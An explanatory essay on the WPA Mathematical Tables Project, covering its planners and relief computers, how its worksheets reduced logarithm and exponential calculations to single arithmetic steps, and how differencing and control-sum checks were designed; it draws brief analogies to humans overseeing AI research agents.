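# Planners as the Bottleneck of the WPA Mathematical Tables Project

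## The Mathematical Tables Project, its relief workers and its mathematicians

The Mathematical Tables Project was a computing office that operated in New York City from 1938 to 1948. For its first five years it was part of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal agency that gave jobs to unemployed Americans. Its sponsor was the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). At its largest, the project had about 450 people doing arithmetic, who were called computers, and about a dozen mathematicians planning the calculations. These planners chose the methods, designed the forms that the computers filled in and reviewed the results.

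Because the project had few planners and many computers, the planners may have limited its output. If so, another hundred computers would have added little without another planner or two. A similar hypothesis applies today where a few experts oversee many AI research agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks with little human input. Whether this hypothesis holds for the project depends partly on who the planners and computers were, and on why there were so few planners and so many computers.

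### What the tables were for

A mathematical table is a printed list of a function's values at regular steps. Before electronic computers, people who needed a sine or a logarithm looked it up, because calculating one to many decimal places was slow. The project's table of natural logarithms, from 1941, fills four volumes. The first two give the logarithms of the whole numbers up to 100,000, to 16 decimal places, in about 500 pages each. The National Bureau of Standards (1945) sold them for two dollars a volume.

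Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, explains how to use the table for a number that is not in it. To find the logarithm of 1.23456, the user looks up the logarithms of 12,345 and 10,000 and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 0.210666. Adding a correction of about 0.000049 for the leftover digit gives 0.210715.

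The time saved by printed tables mattered a great deal to some users. A navigator could need 15 minutes to calculate a position from a sextant reading, and an aeroplane at 200 miles an hour covers 50 miles in that time. A printed table cut the work to a few seconds, according to Time's *Azimuth Project*, a news report on a separate WPA office in Philadelphia that was computing such tables for the Navy.

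The project used pencil and paper mainly because of the WPA, although there were other ways to make tables in 1938. Desk calculators were fairly common by then, according to NSA's *The Mathematical Tables Project*. Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie* describes how Comrie and the astronomer Wallace Eckert had adapted punched-card machines, designed for business, to astronomical and mathematical tables. But a New Atlantis review of David Alan Grier's history *When Computers Were Human* quotes his point that a punched-card tabulator lost its speed advantage if the operator had to spend days setting it up.

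### Relief work and its stigma

The WPA existed to provide jobs, so it had no interest in saving labour. According to its final report, about 8,500,000 people worked for it over eight years, and it employed an average of well over three million at a time in fiscal 1939, its peak year. The agency required the tables project to use labour-intensive methods and limited women to 20 percent of the staff. The project did get a few second-hand adding machines, but according to NIST's *Prehistory*, the planners kept these for calculating starting values and verifying results.

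Accounts of why the project existed differ a little. Boisvert and Lozier write in *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a NIST history, that the Bureau started it to meet a growing demand for accurate tables. Grier writes in *Mathematics for the Unemployed* that the WPA was looking for a large indoor project for jobless New Yorkers and settled on computation after some searching. The demand was real, but the rules fit Grier's version better. Roegel likewise concludes that the purpose was less to finish the calculations quickly than to keep the human computers busy with something useful.

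A WPA job carried a stigma. Rankin, in *Remembering the Women of the Mathematical Tables Project*, recalls that critics called the agency's workers "boondogglers", meaning idlers on public money. Scientists mostly shared this attitude. According to Grier, no successful mathematician would risk their reputation by leading the project. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that mathematicians are successful people, the poor are not successful people, and therefore the poor are not scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, and guessed that the money that fed 450 workers' families would support perhaps 30 students.

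This is worthless as an argument about who can do arithmetic, but it was an accurate sign of how hard it would be to hire planners, because the people with good positions stayed away. They also withheld smaller kinds of help. Outside mathematicians did not answer Blanch's letters or her requests for reviews of the project's mathematics.

There were exceptions. The physicists Hans Bethe and Philip Morse brought problems to the project and recommended it to colleagues. Albert Einstein suggested that his former assistant Cornelius Lanczos spend a year there. Lanczos did, and the project's standing rose. John von Neumann, a leading mathematician, argued that the project's mathematical staff had skills that would be hard to replace.

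### The planners

The mathematicians who did take the jobs were people universities would not hire. Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005) lists them as women, Jews, black people and disabled people, many of whom had advanced degrees but no prospect of a mathematics job during the Depression.

Arnold Lowan, the director, trained as a chemical engineer in Romania before leaving the country, and took a doctorate at Columbia University in 1934. He also spent time at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In 1937 he was teaching evening classes at Brooklyn College.

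Gertrude Blanch directed the project's mathematical work. She came to New York from what is now Poland at the age of ten and finished high school in 1914. Her father died that year, and she spent the next 14 years in clerical jobs to support her mother and herself, rising to office manager for a hat maker. She then earned a degree at New York University and, in 1935, a doctorate at Cornell. Her thesis was in algebraic geometry, which has little to do with calculating tables. Rankin thinks Blanch probably learned how to divide up work in her office jobs. There is no direct evidence for this, but it is hard to see where else she would have learned it.

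After a year of temporary teaching, Blanch went back to bookkeeping. Grier says she worked at a hat store at this point, but MacTutor's *Gertrude Blanch* says it was a camera firm. The hat store job was probably earlier. To keep up her mathematics, she enrolled in Lowan's evening course on relativity. Lowan noticed that her papers were unusually good, and they took the same bus home. In a 1973 interview, Blanch recalled telling him on the bus that she had a doctorate; the next night he told her about the project and asked her to join. The WPA had found its technical director by luck, and she started in February 1938.

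Blanch led the project's group of planners, called the Planning Committee. Ida Rhodes joined it in 1940. She had two mathematics degrees from Cornell and had since worked as a nurse, a schoolteacher, a department-store employee and a bookkeeper in her father's shop. Her nursing experience proved useful because many of the computers had tuberculosis, epilepsy, the effects of polio or other disabilities. Rhodes remembered spending much of each day looking after them. She and Blanch began their own work in the evening, after everybody else had gone home.

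Even good mathematicians needed training before they could work as planners. According to MacTutor's *Ida Rhodes*, none of the 1940 recruits knew numerical analysis, the study of methods for calculating approximate answers. Blanch taught them, with help from experts at the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had its own series of tables.

The planners were also outside the relief system. NSA describes them as non-relief professionals, and NIST reports that the Bureau supported Lowan, Blanch and the small group around them, while the WPA paid the computers. Very few of the hundreds of workers below them had any mathematical education, so only the dozen people at the top fit the description in the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Rhodes, which calls the whole project an effort to relieve unemployment among mathematicians.

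### Computers who could not work alone

*The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* (Grier, 1998) contrasts the project, which mass-produced calculations with unskilled labour, with most computing offices before 1938, which used well-educated assistants who could work independently. Many earlier human computers fit this description. Nicole-Reine Lepaute helped two French scholars calculate the return of Halley's comet in 1757. Maria Mitchell, who computed for the American nautical almanac, discovered a comet. Elizabeth Webb Wilson, who worked on ballistics tables in the First World War, had been the top mathematics student in her class. An office could give people like these a formula and expect them to work out the steps and notice if an answer looked wrong.

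Few of the WPA's computers had finished high school, and many did not understand negative numbers. They needed ruled worksheets that laid out the calculation one arithmetic step at a time and showed where to write each result. Only the planners could design these worksheets, so the Planning Committee now made decisions that an educated assistant would once have made while calculating.

This division of labour was unusual for its time, but Rankin goes a little far in calling it novel. Roegel compares the project to the earlier French office that computed the *Tables du cadastre*, and The New Atlantis describes that office, too, as run like a factory.

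Some computers did become more capable. Blanch organised lunch-hour classes that ran from elementary arithmetic through algebra and trigonometry to college calculus and beyond. Grier credits these classes and the work itself with training many of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference book published in 1964.

### How many people, and when

Work began in January 1938. According to NIST, the staff had reached 450 by 1940. The Christian Science Monitor reports more than 300 computers that year, half of them working with pencil and paper. The figures may refer to different months, or the larger one may include people who were not computers.

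Grier gives 450 computers and 12 mathematicians at the project's peak, which makes the planner ratio, the number of computers per planner, 37.5 to 1. This figure is rough because the two numbers may not be from the same month, and NIST's 450 is the whole staff. Other evidence suggests a similar ratio. The last two volumes of the logarithm table credit a technical staff of ten, which would make the ratio 45 to 1. The Philadelphia office had some 250 relief workers and six mathematicians, or about 42 to 1. About 40 computers per mathematician seems to have been workable in WPA computing generally, not only under Blanch.

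The project declined during the war. Raymond Clare Archibald (1943), a professor at Brown University, described its state in the first issue of *Mathematical Tables and other Aids to Computation*, a National Research Council quarterly that he edited. The project was down to 250 human computers. The Bureau of Standards and the Navy's Hydrographic Office had taken over 47 of its members, and Archibald warned that many unfinished tables might never appear unless a larger nucleus of the group survived and had calculating machines. He did not say how many of the 47 were planners. MacTutor's statement that the Bureau took over most of the staff in 1942 conflicts with his numbers.

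The sources also disagree about when the WPA period ended. In January 1943, Archibald expected closure by 1 February. According to the Bureau's 1945 circular, the WPA ran the project until March 1943. NSA puts the end of the WPA itself in 1942. March is the best of these dates because the Bureau was describing a handover in which it received the project, while Archibald was announcing a plan.

The remaining staff worked for wartime research agencies and had better tools. Blanch remembered "a much smaller group, but we had equipment", including IBM machines. The National Bureau of Standards' *Activities in Applied Mathematics 1946-1947* (1947) records 48 people on 1 July 1946 and 60 on 30 June 1947. The project grew by absorbing a Hydrographic Office group in New York that its staff had supervised throughout the war. Lowan was still the director, and Blanch and Milton Abramowitz, who had joined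 in 1938 with a bachelor's degree, were his chief assistants.

Roughly 25 people moved to Washington in 1948 to form the Bureau's Computation Laboratory. Boisvert and Lozier date the move to 1947, probably because the Bureau set up the laboratory's parent division in July of that year. Blanch went to Los Angeles instead, and Lowan to Yeshiva University.

### Twenty-eight volumes or thirty-seven

Sources also disagree about output. Grier and NSA count 28 published volumes, while NIST and Boisvert and Lozier count 37. The difference seems to be one of definition. Roegel's list of the main tables, taken from Grier, adds up to 28 and runs to 1949. The Bureau's circular numbers its publications from MT1 to MT32, but MT15 is not the project's work, and everything from MT18 onwards is a reprint of a journal article, between 2 and 28 pages long. If a two-page reprint counts the same as the 535-page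 table of exponentials, the series could easily have reached 37 by 1946, when Boisvert and Lozier's count ends.

The 28 long volumes are the better measure of output. Sixteen of them are dated 1942 or earlier, when relief workers were still doing the arithmetic. The other 12 came later, though the WPA's human computers had already begun some of them.

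## How a worksheet reduced a formula to single arithmetic steps

Each of the project's 28 long volumes began with the planners, who alone could decide which function to tabulate, how far apart to put the entries and how to calculate them. They then turned the method into a worksheet, and had to finish nearly all the thinking before the first sheet reached the computing floor.

### Choosing a table and finding a method

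The project started with an easy table. The first title on Roegel's list, from 1939, gives the first ten powers of every whole number up to 1,000. A computer can make this table by multiplication alone, since each power is the previous one times the original number, although the tenth power of 999 has 30 digits. Tables of exponentials, sines and cosines came next. Tables of Bessel functions of complex arguments, which physicists use for waves in round objects, took much more mathematics to plan and did not come out until 1943.

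The planners also had to choose the step between entries. A user who needs a value between two entries has to interpolate, or estimate it from the entries on either side. If the steps are small, a straight line between those entries is good enough. Between whole numbers near 100,000, for example, it gives a logarithm correct to about ten decimal places. A user who wants all 16 places needs a longer formula, and Roegel points out that it depends on second differences (the differences between successive differences), which the volumes do not list.

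Most table makers had to weigh the reader's convenience against the cost of extra entries, but that cost mattered less to an agency that wanted to keep people employed. Halving the interval between entries doubled the work for the computers but barely changed the worksheet, so each plan also provided more work when the intervals were small.

Finding a method could be slow because applied mathematics had no central journal at the time. Grier writes that useful results were scattered across a dozen fields, including astronomy and electrical engineering. Blanch sent assistants to look for them in the libraries of Columbia, New York University and the United Engineering Society.

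For the table of natural logarithms, the planners started from values that were more than 160 years old. (The natural logarithm of x, written ln x, is the power of e, about 2.718, that equals x.) Isaac Wolfram, a Dutch artillery lieutenant, had spent six years calculating logarithms to 48 decimal places, and they were published in 1778. He covered every whole number up to 2,200, then the primes and some other numbers up to 10,009. Illness kept him from finishing six of the logarithms, so the project used a 1794 reprint that filled the gaps. Some values were still wrong. Roegel lists 13 errors that the project found, mostly or entirely misprints.

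Wolfram's numbers were useful to the project, but his methods would have suited it poorly. To find ln 3343, he could use the fact that 7 × 3343 is 23,401, one more than 23,400, whose only prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 13. The logarithms of those small primes, the logarithm of 7 and a short series then give the answer. But someone with a feel for numbers has to find a suitable multiple for each prime. There are 8,361 primes between 10,009 and 100,000, so this would have taken the planners a long time. They needed a formula that worked the same way for every prime, even if it meant more arithmetic.

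Most functions had no table like Wolfram's to supply starting values, so the planners had to calculate these themselves. They had kept the project's few adding machines partly for this purpose. Grier (2017), writing on an email list for historians of computing, says the computers then worked out the remaining values, usually by some form of interpolation. He adds that the project relied on Taylor's theorem until Lanczos broadened its methods after 1943.

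Taylor's theorem was useful here because it replaces a smooth function over a short stretch with a polynomial, which is a sum of multiples of x, x², x³ and so on. Anyone who can add can extend a table of a polynomial. The squares of 10, 11 and 12 are 100, 121 and 144. The gaps between them are 21 and 23, so the next gap is 25 and the next square is 169. Continuing this way produces a table of x² without multiplication. Higher powers need more columns of gaps, but the work is still addition, or subtraction where a gap is negative.

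### Groups for single operations

The planners broke each formula into additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, and grouped the computers by operation. According to NIST, most of the computers only added. Fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two people did division. Washington Technology lists the same four groups and calls the last one a "teeny long-division group". People could move between groups. Rankin writes that Blanch watched how the computers handled addition and put the better-trained ones on harder operations.

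Any long multiplication can be done as a series of one-digit multiplications followed by an addition. To square 10,037, a computer multiplies it by 7, by 3 and by 1, and writes each answer in the columns that match the digit's place. This gives 70,259, 301,110 and 100,370,000. Someone from the addition group adds the three numbers and gets 100,741,369.

Division is harder to break up because long division takes some judgement. A person has to guess each digit of the answer and go back if the guess was wrong. With only one or two people doing division on the floor, the planners had a good reason to prefer formulas with few divisions.

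### The black and red pencils

Blanch had the computers write positive numbers in black pencil and negative numbers in red, instead of first explaining negative numbers to those who did not understand them. A sign on the wall gave the rules for addition. NIST reports that black plus black made black, red plus red made red, and for mixed colours the computers had to "hand the sheets to Group 2". Rankin describes the same sign and identifies Group 2 as the subtraction team.

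The rules follow from how signed numbers add. To add −5 and −3, a person can ignore the signs, add 5 and 3, and write the 8 in red. To add −5 and 3, they have to subtract 3 from 5 and write the 2 in red, the colour of the 5. Someone who knew only how to add would get every mixed-colour sum wrong. Group 2 therefore needed to know how to subtract the smaller number from the larger and copy the larger one's colour, but they did not need to understand negative numbers.

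The planners could not always sort these cases out beforehand, because whether a row mixes colours can depend on the numbers in it, and in a long table the sign may change partway down the page. The computers had to notice these cases as they worked, and the pencils made this easy because a computer only had to check whether two colours matched.

The sign solved a problem of supervision, because it is often much easier to recognise a case one cannot handle than to handle it. When the adders recognised a mixed sum, they passed the sheet to another computer rather than to a planner. If each mixed sum had gone to the Planning Committee, a dozen mathematicians would have spent their days on subtraction.

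### How the sheets were laid out

The worksheets looked much like modern spreadsheets. Grier says the steps of the calculation usually ran down the leftmost column, and the columns to the right held the results from different starting values. A computer could therefore do the same operation many times across a row. Grier traces this layout to the papers of Nevil Maskelyne, who ran the British *Nautical Almanac* in the 18th century.

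When asked whether planners had used diagrams to guide human computers, Grier said he had found very few, partly because there was little movement of work to draw. He knew of no calculation that ran beyond a single worksheet, and no office that worked like an assembly line, with each sheet following a fixed route. As far as he could tell, the planners put the sheets in a central place and the computers picked the ones they wanted to do.

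This seems to conflict with the wall sign, which had computers handing sheets to another group. Grier was describing computing offices in general, so the tables project may have been a partial exception. But both accounts could also be right, because a sheet could hold a complete calculation and still change hands when the person working on it could not do the next step. In that case, no planner had to schedule the move.

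The worksheets suited calculations whose steps were the same whatever the numbers turned out to be. Grier says that the computers rarely had to make decisions. He found no good example of an office mass-producing Gaussian elimination, a method for solving many equations at once. Offices that did such work gave it to skilled individuals, who did not need or want a worksheet. So the planners could hand over long calculations, such as a 30-digit multiplication, but not short ones that depended on judgement.

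A computer did not need to know what a calculation was for. During the war, the project took on secret work, and Blanch became good at preparing it so that the staff could not guess the problem. According to Grier, she left out physical descriptions, the units of the quantities and the assumptions behind the analysis. The computers could still do the arithmetic. An educated assistant would have wanted this information to judge whether an answer was plausible, but the WPA's computers already left that judgement to the planners and the checks they designed.

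### A worked example: the logarithm of 10,037

The 1941 table of natural logarithms shows how much a planner could leave to the computers. Roegel explains the method. The original worksheets may have looked different from the one below.

Most entries needed only addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The number 10,036 is 2 × 2 × 13 × 193, and Wolfram's table has the logarithms of all of these. Adding them gives:

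ln 10,036 = 0.69314 71805 59945 3 + 0.69314 71805 59945 3 + 2.56494 93574 61536 7 + 5.26269 01889 04885 6 = 9.21393 39074 86312 9

In the same way, 10,038 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 239, and its logarithm comes to 9.21413 31702 14879 0. About 81,600 of the roughly 90,000 whole numbers between 10,009 and 100,000 are products like these. A planner did not have to find the factors, because the British Association had published a table in 1935 with the factors of every number below 100,000.

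The project calculated to 20 decimal places and rounded to 16 at the end, because small rounding errors add up. For example, 65,536 is 2 multiplied by itself 16 times, so its logarithm is 16 × ln 2. If ln 2 is first rounded to 16 places, the result ends in 248, but the correct ending is 250. Carrying four more digits keeps the error well beyond the last printed digit. This made every addition longer, but the office had hundreds of people to do the adding.

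The number 10,037, however, is prime, so it has no smaller factors to add up. For primes above 10,009 the project used the neighbours on either side, which are always even and so always have factors. The average of their logarithms is slightly less than ln n, because the curve of the logarithm bends downwards. To see how much less, note that

[ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] / 2 = ½ ln(n² − 1)

The shortfall is therefore ½ ln[n² / (n² − 1)]. There is a standard series for logarithms of this kind:

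½ ln[(1 + x) / (1 − x)] = x + x³/3 + x⁵/5 + …

If x is 1/(2n² − 1), the fraction on the left becomes exactly n² / (n² − 1). This gives the project's formula:

ln n = [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] / 2 + 1/(2n² − 1) + 1/[3(2n² − 1)³] + …

For n = 10,037, the first correction is 1/201,482,737, or about 4.96 × 10⁻⁹. The next term is about 4.1 × 10⁻²⁶, so its first nonzero digit is in the 26th decimal place. This term shrinks as n grows, so a planner who has shown this once can drop it for every prime in the table.

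The choice of series saved a lot of work. The more familiar series for ln(1 + y), with y = 1/(n² − 1), would also give the correction, but its second term is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 10,037, which is too big to ignore at 20 places. The term stays too big until n reaches about 84,000, so the worksheet would have needed extra rows for most of the 8,361 primes.

The following worksheet is a reconstruction, not a copy of a surviving sheet. It uses the 16-place logarithms from Roegel's reconstruction of volume I, and a second column for the prime 10,039 shows how one set of instructions covered many numbers.

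| Step | Instruction | n = 10,037 | n = 10,039 | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Choose the formula, the number of places and the order of the steps | | | **Planner**, once for all 8,361 primes |
| 1 | Copy ln(n − 1) from a finished sheet | 9.21393 39074 86312 9 | 9.21413 31702 14879 0 | Any computer |
| 2 | Copy ln(n + 1) from a finished sheet | 9.21413 31702 14879 0 | 9.21433 23932 45720 2 | Any computer |
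| 3 | Add lines 1 and 2 | 18.42806 70777 01191 9 | 18.42846 55634 60599 2 | Addition group |
| 4 | Multiply line 3 by 5 and move the decimal point one place left | 9.21403 35388 50595 95 | 9.21423 27817 30299 60 | Multiplication group |
| 5 | Multiply n by n | 100,741,369 | 100,781,521 | Multiplication group, then addition group |
| 6 | Add line 5 to itself | 201,482,738 | 201,563,042 | Addition group |
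| 7 | Subtract 1 from line 6 | 201,482,737 | 201,563,041 | Subtraction group |
| 8 | Divide 1 by line 7 | 0.00000 00049 63204 37 | 0.00000 00049 61226 99 | Division group, or a **planner** with a machine |
| 9 | Add lines 4 and 8 | 9.21403 35438 13800 32 | 9.21423 27866 91526 59 | Addition group |
| 10 | Round line 9 to 16 places | 9.21403 35438 13800 3 | 9.21423 27866 91526 6 | Any computer |
| After | Review the finished column | | | **Planner** |

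Both results agree with the table in all 16 places. Line 4 multiplies by 5 and moves the decimal point, which gives the same result as halving. This is a small example of how a planner can spare the dividers work. The project may have used this trick, but that is a guess.

Line 8 is awkward because it is a long division by a nine-digit number, and the direct method needs one for every prime. That is a lot of work for one or two people, and Roegel does not say who did it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that only half the computers used pencil and paper in 1940, which suggests that the other half had machines by then. Those machines might have helped. Alternatively, the planners could have calculated the correction for a few values of n and had the computers interpolate between them. The correction changes smoothly, falling by only 0.04 percent from 10,037 to 10,039.

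The planners also had to plan the order in which they released the sheets. For example, the prime 20,123 has the neighbour 20,122, which is 2 × 10,061, and 10,061 is itself a prime above 10,009. Nobody could start on ln 20,123 until ln 10,061 was finished, and a mistake in ln 10,061 would carry over into ln 20,122 and ln 20,123. If the computers chose their own sheets from a central pile, the planners had to control what was in it. Releasing the numbers in ascending order would have been enough, since the prime factors of n − 1 and n + 1 are always smaller than n when n is one of these primes.

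So even this table, one of the more elementary in the series, took some real mathematics to plan. But almost all of that work came at the beginning, and the same few decisions then applied to thousands of primes.

### A hundred thousand values from one subtraction

Volumes III and IV of the logarithm table took even less planning. They give the logarithms of decimal numbers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.0001, about 100,000 entries in all. Each number is a whole number divided by 10,000, so the computers only had to take the whole number's logarithm from volumes I and II and subtract ln 10,000, which is 4 ln 10. Roegel gives the example ln 0.2805 = ln 2805 − 4 ln 10.

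The constant is 9.21034 03719 76182 73607 to 20 places in every row. The worksheet's only instructions are to subtract this constant and then round to 16 places.

The order of those instructions matters. The entry for 0.0050 comes from ln 50. If a computer rounds both ln 50 and the constant to 16 places before subtracting the constant, the answer is −5.29831 73665 48036 6. Subtracting with 20 places gives −5.29831 73665 48036 67745, which rounds to −5.29831 73665 48036 7, the value in Roegel's reconstruction of volume III. Only the planner has to know why the rounding comes last, because the computer follows the order on the sheet.

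The logarithm of any number below 1 is negative, which complicated the first 9,999 logarithms in volume III. Because these all come at the start, the planners could deal with them in advance, without relying on the wall sign. For those rows, the computers could subtract the logarithm from the constant and write the answer in red. From 1 onwards, they could subtract the constant from the logarithm and write the answer in black.

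Volumes III and IV nevertheless credit ten technical staff, three more than volumes I and II. This is odd if the credits reflect the amount of planning. Unlike the earlier list, the later one is alphabetical, so it may simply name everyone who was on the staff at the time. If the three extra people did work on these volumes, they were probably checking results, because there was almost nothing left to plan.

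## How checks were built so that unskilled workers could run them

The four volumes of logarithms hold about 200,000 entries. A planner who spent one minute rechecking each would have needed more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work, for a single title. The planners therefore had to hand over most of the checking too. According to NSA, one group of computers did the calculations and another looked for errors. The second group probably knew no more mathematics than the first, so its checks had to consist of simple arithmetic with a known answer.

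### Why repeating a calculation was not enough

The simplest check is to have a second person repeat the calculation. Blanch quickly learned that two or even three repetitions were not enough. Grier explains that people who do the same calculation with the same technique are likely to make the same mistakes.

Some of these shared errors would have come from the planners. Suppose a planner had put the rounding before the subtraction on the worksheet for volume III. Every computer who followed the sheet correctly would have got the same wrong last digit for the logarithm of 0.0050, and their agreement would have made the entry look safe. (AI agents built on the same model can agree on a wrong answer in a similar way.)

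Repeating a calculation does not reveal an error in the values it starts from. Roegel writes that the project found the 13 faulty logarithms in Wolfram's table by comparing the first 20 decimal places of all his values with its own. Seven of the 13 are logarithms of primes, the smallest of which is 829. If the planners had used the faulty logarithm of 829, the error would have carried over to the logarithms of the other 119 multiples of 829 below 100,000, and computers repeating the additions would not have noticed it.

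Repeating a calculation can work as a check when there is little room for a wrong method. H. T. Davis gives an example in *Recent Mathematical Tables* (1945), in a review of two tables of powers. Around 1873 the British mathematician J. W. L. Glaisher had a table of powers in duplicate and planned a third, independent calculation before printing it. The table was never published, but the British Association later built its own table around a surviving proof copy and found no errors in Glaisher's calculations. But most of the project's functions were harder to calculate than powers.

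### Differencing

Blanch's solution was differencing, in which a worker subtracts each entry in a table from the next, then repeatedly does the same with the resulting differences. For polynomials, which the project used for most of its values, the differences eventually become constant, so an error shows up as a jump in a column that should be smooth.

For example, the right-hand column below lists the cubes of the numbers from 1 to 8, but with 126 instead of 125.

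| | Correct table | Table with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216, 343, 512 | 1, 8, 27, 64, **126**, 216, 343, 512 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61, 91, 127, 169 | 7, 19, 37, 62, 90, 127, 169 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42 | 12, 18, 25, 28, 37, 42 |
| Third differences | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 7, 3, 9, 5 |

In the list of cubes, 126 in place of 125 is easy to miss, but it changes the third differences, which should all be 6. Anyone who can subtract can do the 18 subtractions and see that some of the results are not 6, without knowing what a cube is.

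Working out what went wrong takes more knowledge. The last four third differences are off by +1, −3, +3 and −1. A single wrong entry always produces these proportions, so a planner who recognises them can tell that the fifth cube is 1 too large. A mistake in the checking leaves a different pattern. If the cubes are right but the checker subtracts 64 from 125 and writes 62, the third differences come out as 6, 7, 4, 7, 6. They are off by +1, −2 and +1, which shows that the error is in the subtraction rather than the table. Two wrong entries close together produce overlapping patterns, which are harder to interpret.

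Grier writes that the computers took the differences, but he does not say who interpreted the breaks. It was probably the planners, with their few adding machines, or their most experienced assistants. This would have been manageable, because if the computers got one entry in a thousand wrong, the planners would have had about 200 breaks to investigate in the logarithm table instead of 200,000 entries to check.

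### Differencing before rounding

Logarithms are not polynomials, so their differences never become exactly constant, but they do shrink quickly. Near 10,000 the fourth differences of the logarithm table are about six units in the 16th decimal place, and near 100,000 they are about six units in the 20th. A planner had to work out these sizes beforehand so that the checkers knew what to expect.

Rounding makes the check less sensitive. Each rounded entry can be off by up to half a unit in its last place. A fourth difference combines five entries, with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, so rounding alone can shift it by as much as eight units. An error of one unit in a single entry shifts it by at most six, so differencing a rounded table cannot reliably catch an error of 1 in the last digit.

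The project avoided most of this problem by differencing the 20-place values first. An error of one unit in the 16th place is 10,000 units in the 20th, which is impossible to miss. The computers then rounded the values to 16 places and took differences again to look for slips in the rounding and copying. Roegel expects a few errors of one unit in the 20th place got through. Such an error would hardly ever matter, because it changes the printed digit only when the four dropped digits are almost exactly at the halfway point, about one time in 10,000.

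### Sums of ten

Control sums took even less work than differencing, because they needed only one comparison for a whole group of entries. A checker added up the group and compared the total with one that was already known. For example, the cubes from 1 to 8 should add up to (8 × 9 / 2)², or 1,296, but the list with 126 in place of 125 adds up to 1,297. Unlike differencing, a control sum does not show which entry is wrong. It also misses two errors that cancel each other out, or two entries that have been swapped.

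The computers checked the logarithms by adding the 20-place values in groups of ten. Every entry in volumes III and IV equals an entry in volumes I and II minus 4 ln 10, so the sums of corresponding groups had to differ by 40 ln 10, or about 92.10340. For example, the logarithms of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 add up to 15.10441, and those of 0.0001 to 0.0010 add up to −76.99899, which is 92.10340 less.

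This was a good check on the subtraction but not on the original logarithms. An error in the logarithm of 2,805 would have carried over unchanged to the logarithm of 0.2805, and the two sums would still have differed by exactly 40 ln 10.

### Checks designed along with the table

The 1939 table of exponentials, which has more than 53,000 values of eˣ and e⁻ˣ, shows how much of the checking the planners could prepare in advance. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's tables of the exponential function* (Roegel, 2017) describes the table.

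The project began by calculating 72 key values directly from the series for eˣ, although C. E. Van Orstrand had already published them in 1921. The computers then filled in the values between them by repeated multiplication. Multiplying e^0.0001 by itself gives e^0.0002, and multiplying that by e^0.0001 gives e^0.0003. Every tenth result had to match a key value, so a mistake could affect only a few values before somebody noticed it.

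The next check, called the Curvature Test, used three neighbouring entries. With h = 0.0001, the computers worked out

eˣ⁺ʰ + eˣ⁻ʰ − 2eˣ − 10⁻⁸eˣ − 10⁻¹⁶eˣ/12

For x up to 1, this is always less than 10⁻²⁶. The worksheets went to 25 places, so the answer had to be zero apart from a unit or two of rounding. Multiplying by 10⁻⁸ only means moving the decimal point eight places, and the rest is addition, subtraction and a division by 12. The computers tested every second entry, which covered all of them because each test also used the entries on either side.

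A "Geometric Test" then caught mistakes in the final manuscript. Ten successive entries in the part of the table with 0.0001 steps must add up to the first entry times 10.0045014…, so someone could calculate the right totals in advance and a checker only had to add and compare. Finally, the computers took fourth differences in groups of five entries, each starting on the last entry of the previous group. The planners allowed a deviation of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ times eˣ. This is much finer than the rounding in an 18-place table, so the computers probably used the longer worksheet values.

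A mathematician had to derive each of these tests and decide how large a deviation was acceptable. That work was the same whether the test covered ten entries or 10,000.

### Errors that leave the differences smooth

Differencing finds entries that do not fit their neighbours, so it cannot find a mistake that affects all of them equally. If the planners had written down 4 ln 10 with one wrong digit, all 100,000 entries in volumes III and IV would have been wrong by the same amount, and the error would have cancelled out in every subtraction. The sums of ten would have exposed it only if somebody had calculated 40 ln 10 separately, instead of multiplying the wrong constant by ten. The entry for 1.0000 would also have revealed it, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, but only if somebody had thought to check that entry.

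Something similar happened in Earle Buckingham's 1935 manual of gear design, which was unrelated to the project. A reviewer in *Mathematical Tables—Errata* (1943) traced the errors in its table for converting degrees to radians. Whoever made the table added 0.01745329 for each degree, dropping the later digits (the full value begins 0.0174532925). By 18 degrees the entries were about four and a half units too low in the eighth decimal place, though the differences between entries looked perfectly regular.

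The table maker noticed this by comparing the entry for 18 degrees with π/10. They raised the last four entries by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units so that the differences would not jump, then carried on with the same short constant instead of starting again. At 45 degrees the error was more than seven units. Elsewhere in the manual, the reviewer found five errors in the cotangents that second differences would have shown easily. Three were probably copying mistakes.

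The best protection against a smooth error is a table that someone else computed by a different method. The project had one in Alexander John Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*, which gives base-10 logarithms to 20 places. Multiplying these by ln 10 converts them to natural logarithms. The checkers first added Thompson's values in groups of ten, so they needed about 8,000 long multiplications instead of 80,000. According to Roegel, they found no errors in either table.

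This result is strong evidence that the project's formula for primes was right and that its computers applied it correctly. The comparison did not cover the whole table, because it started at 10,000 and Thompson had not yet published the logarithms of the numbers from 20,000 to 30,000.

Other mistakes were in how the numbers were presented. Volume III usually prints the minus sign only on every fifth logarithm, and leaves it out even when the whole-number part changes in between. The entry for 0.0004 therefore reads 7.82404… when the logarithm is −7.82404…. The digits are correct, but the missing sign could easily mislead a reader.

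No arithmetical check could test the choice of function either. In its 1945 list, the National Bureau of Standards marks the project's first table, of the powers of whole numbers, as superseded by the larger British table of 1940. Davis found the project's table somewhat easier to use where the two overlapped, but the duplication shows why the planners needed to know what other table makers were doing.

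The Bureau says that the project continually exchanged views with outstanding mathematicians, physicists and engineers about what to tabulate. This probably overstates how regular the help was, since many of Blanch's letters went unanswered. But the planners did discuss the contents of the exponential table with Van Orstrand before they made it.

### How accurate the tables were

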